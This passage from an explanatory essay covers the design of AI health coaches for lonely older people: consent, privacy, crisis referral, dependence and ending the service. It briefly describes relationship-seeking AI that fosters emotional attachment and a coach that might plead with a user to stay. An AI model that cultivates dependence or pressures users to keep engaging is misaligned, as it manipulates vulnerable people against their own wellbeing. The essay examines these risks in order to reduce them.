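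Other projects give families more control. *Managing Cognitive Decline Through a Social Robot–Based Intervention* (Amabili, Maranesi and colleagues, 2025) describes engAGE, a European project for older people with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems short of dementia), in which relatives could edit the calendar, photographs and radio stations on the user's tablet. This spares the user much of the work of changing settings. But a relative who edits the calendar can also change how the user spends the day, so the user should at least be able to see what has been changed and undo it.

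The daughter's second wish raises a question of privacy. ElliQ's code lets the robot share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. The widow could, for example, let the coach tell her daughter that she has missed three walks but not what she said about her husband. Emergencies are best discussed before one happens, because respecting a refusal may seem reckless when someone has stopped eating. When she signs up, the widow could agree that the coach will contact a named person if she appears to be in danger, and the clinic could explain what would trigger the call.

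Her ability to make these decisions may decline. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* advises services to ask for consent regularly, repeat information about the technology, and offer advance directives and a proxy who can sign. For people who can no longer discuss consent, Hung and colleagues describe watching for signs of willingness. Mr Lee, a care-home resident with advanced dementia and no family, could not sign a form. A care aide who knew him noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when other residents used a robot, and argued for including him. Staff then watched for signs that he wanted to stop, such as turning away. When someone who lives alone uses a voice coach, nobody is in the room to notice these signs, which is a good reason not to leave a person with advanced dementia alone with one.

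If the widow says that she meant the point of living, the coach should bring in a human straight away and tell her so, for example by saying, "I'm asking Maria, who is a nurse, to ring you now." The coach should also tell her when it takes over again, so that she doesn't have to guess who is listening, as participants in the EMPATHIC study would have had to. Experts have yet to agree on how AI tools should refer people in crisis, and a researcher at a workshop reported in WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) said they urgently need to.

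A service doesn't need a nurse for every user, though any staff will reduce the savings that automation was meant to bring. In an invented example, a coach has 500 users, and one in 50 needs to talk to a person on a given evening. At ten minutes per call, that would take 100 minutes of a nurse's time. In engAGE, a therapist or psychologist instead supervised weekly robot sessions for groups of four or five. A service that can't afford either arrangement should tell users when nobody is available and give them the phone number of a service that is open.

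### Watching for dependence

The APA lists signs of over-reliance that users can watch for, including preferring a chatbot to people, hiding their use of it and spending excessive time with it. Software can measure usage time, but the Guangzhou researchers learned little about loneliness from usage time by itself. To detect the other signs automatically, a company might have to analyse everything the widow says. That would be intrusive, and she might stop confiding in the coach if she knew.

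Asking the widow would be less intrusive. *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well*, advice from the American National Council on Aging, recommends regular check-ins about how an older person is using the tool. A nurse could ask every few months whether the widow can calm herself without the coach and whether she has tried to cut down. This would miss some cases, because someone who hides their use from others may also hide it from the nurse. The clinic could accept that, or offer the widow closer monitoring and let her decide.

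Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests also asking users how much they enjoy the conversations and how sad they feel when they end. About 23% of participants grew sadder at the end of conversations while liking the AI less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Most of these people were presumably coping well, so a clinic should treat the pattern as a reason to talk to the user, not as a diagnosis.

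Developers can also make dependence less likely. ElliQ limits how often it starts a conversation each day and suggests contact with other people, such as a call to a friend. The APA recommends prompts to take a break. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderately relationship-seeking AI produced the strongest attachment, so toning down a very affectionate coach may not be enough. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level, so a developer who keeps a model's default manner may already have a coach that encourages attachment.

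The APA also recommends limiting the AI's memory so that users do not imagine a continuous relationship, but this suits a health coach badly. A coach that forgot everything might ask the widow every evening whether she was married. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI that could use their earlier conversations, and this had little effect on attachment, though it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend. A better compromise would be to let the coach remember the facts it needs and let the widow see and delete them.

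### Ending the service

A user's time with a coach can end because the service closes or the company replaces the model behind it. When Kirk and colleagues' trial ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their AI, even though it took extra time. Those who did were much sadder about conversations ending than those who didn't. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse for it, compared with no more than 3.5% for the other versions. A curt farewell may therefore be unkind even when users don't see the coach as a friend.

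A clinic could tell the widow at the start how long the funding will last, remind her two months before it ends, and reduce the conversations from daily to weekly while introducing her to a walking group or a volunteer who can phone her. She should be able to keep her records and say goodbye without the coach pleading with her to stay. If a new model replaces the old one, the clinic should warn her that her coach may sound different, so she doesn't think she has offended it.

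Running a service for two more months costs money, and a long farewell might upset some people more than a short one. The two months are a guess, because Kirk and colleagues did not compare gradual endings with sudden ones. But the clinic can budget for the ending in advance and let users stop at once if they prefer.

### Measuring health instead of time

Companies like to measure how long people use a product because the software records it automatically and the result is available the same day. Health outcomes take longer and cost more to measure. Time spent is worth recording, since a coach can't help anyone if nobody uses it, but it becomes misleading when developers treat it as the goal. A developer who tested only the first conversation in Kirk and colleagues' trial would have chosen the relationship-seeking AI as clearly more engaging, and would have missed that its appeal faded and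 that it didn't benefit health.

engAGE planned its measurements better. Its six-month trial recorded how often people used the service, but its main outcomes were memory and other mental abilities, and it also measured loneliness, well-being and the strain on carers. Its weakness is the comparison. Forty people received the robot, the app and a therapist's weekly company, while nine received a booklet. Even if the first group did better, nobody could tell whether the robot or the company had helped.

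The WHO-supported workshop recommended that monitoring also cover long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, and one participant called for independent investment to test these effects. For the widow's coach, a clinic could track how far she walks, whether she takes her tablets, how lonely she feels and how often she sees other people. The clinic would then record a success if she joined a walking group and stopped talking to the coach, even though a company that measured time spent with the coach would record a lost user.
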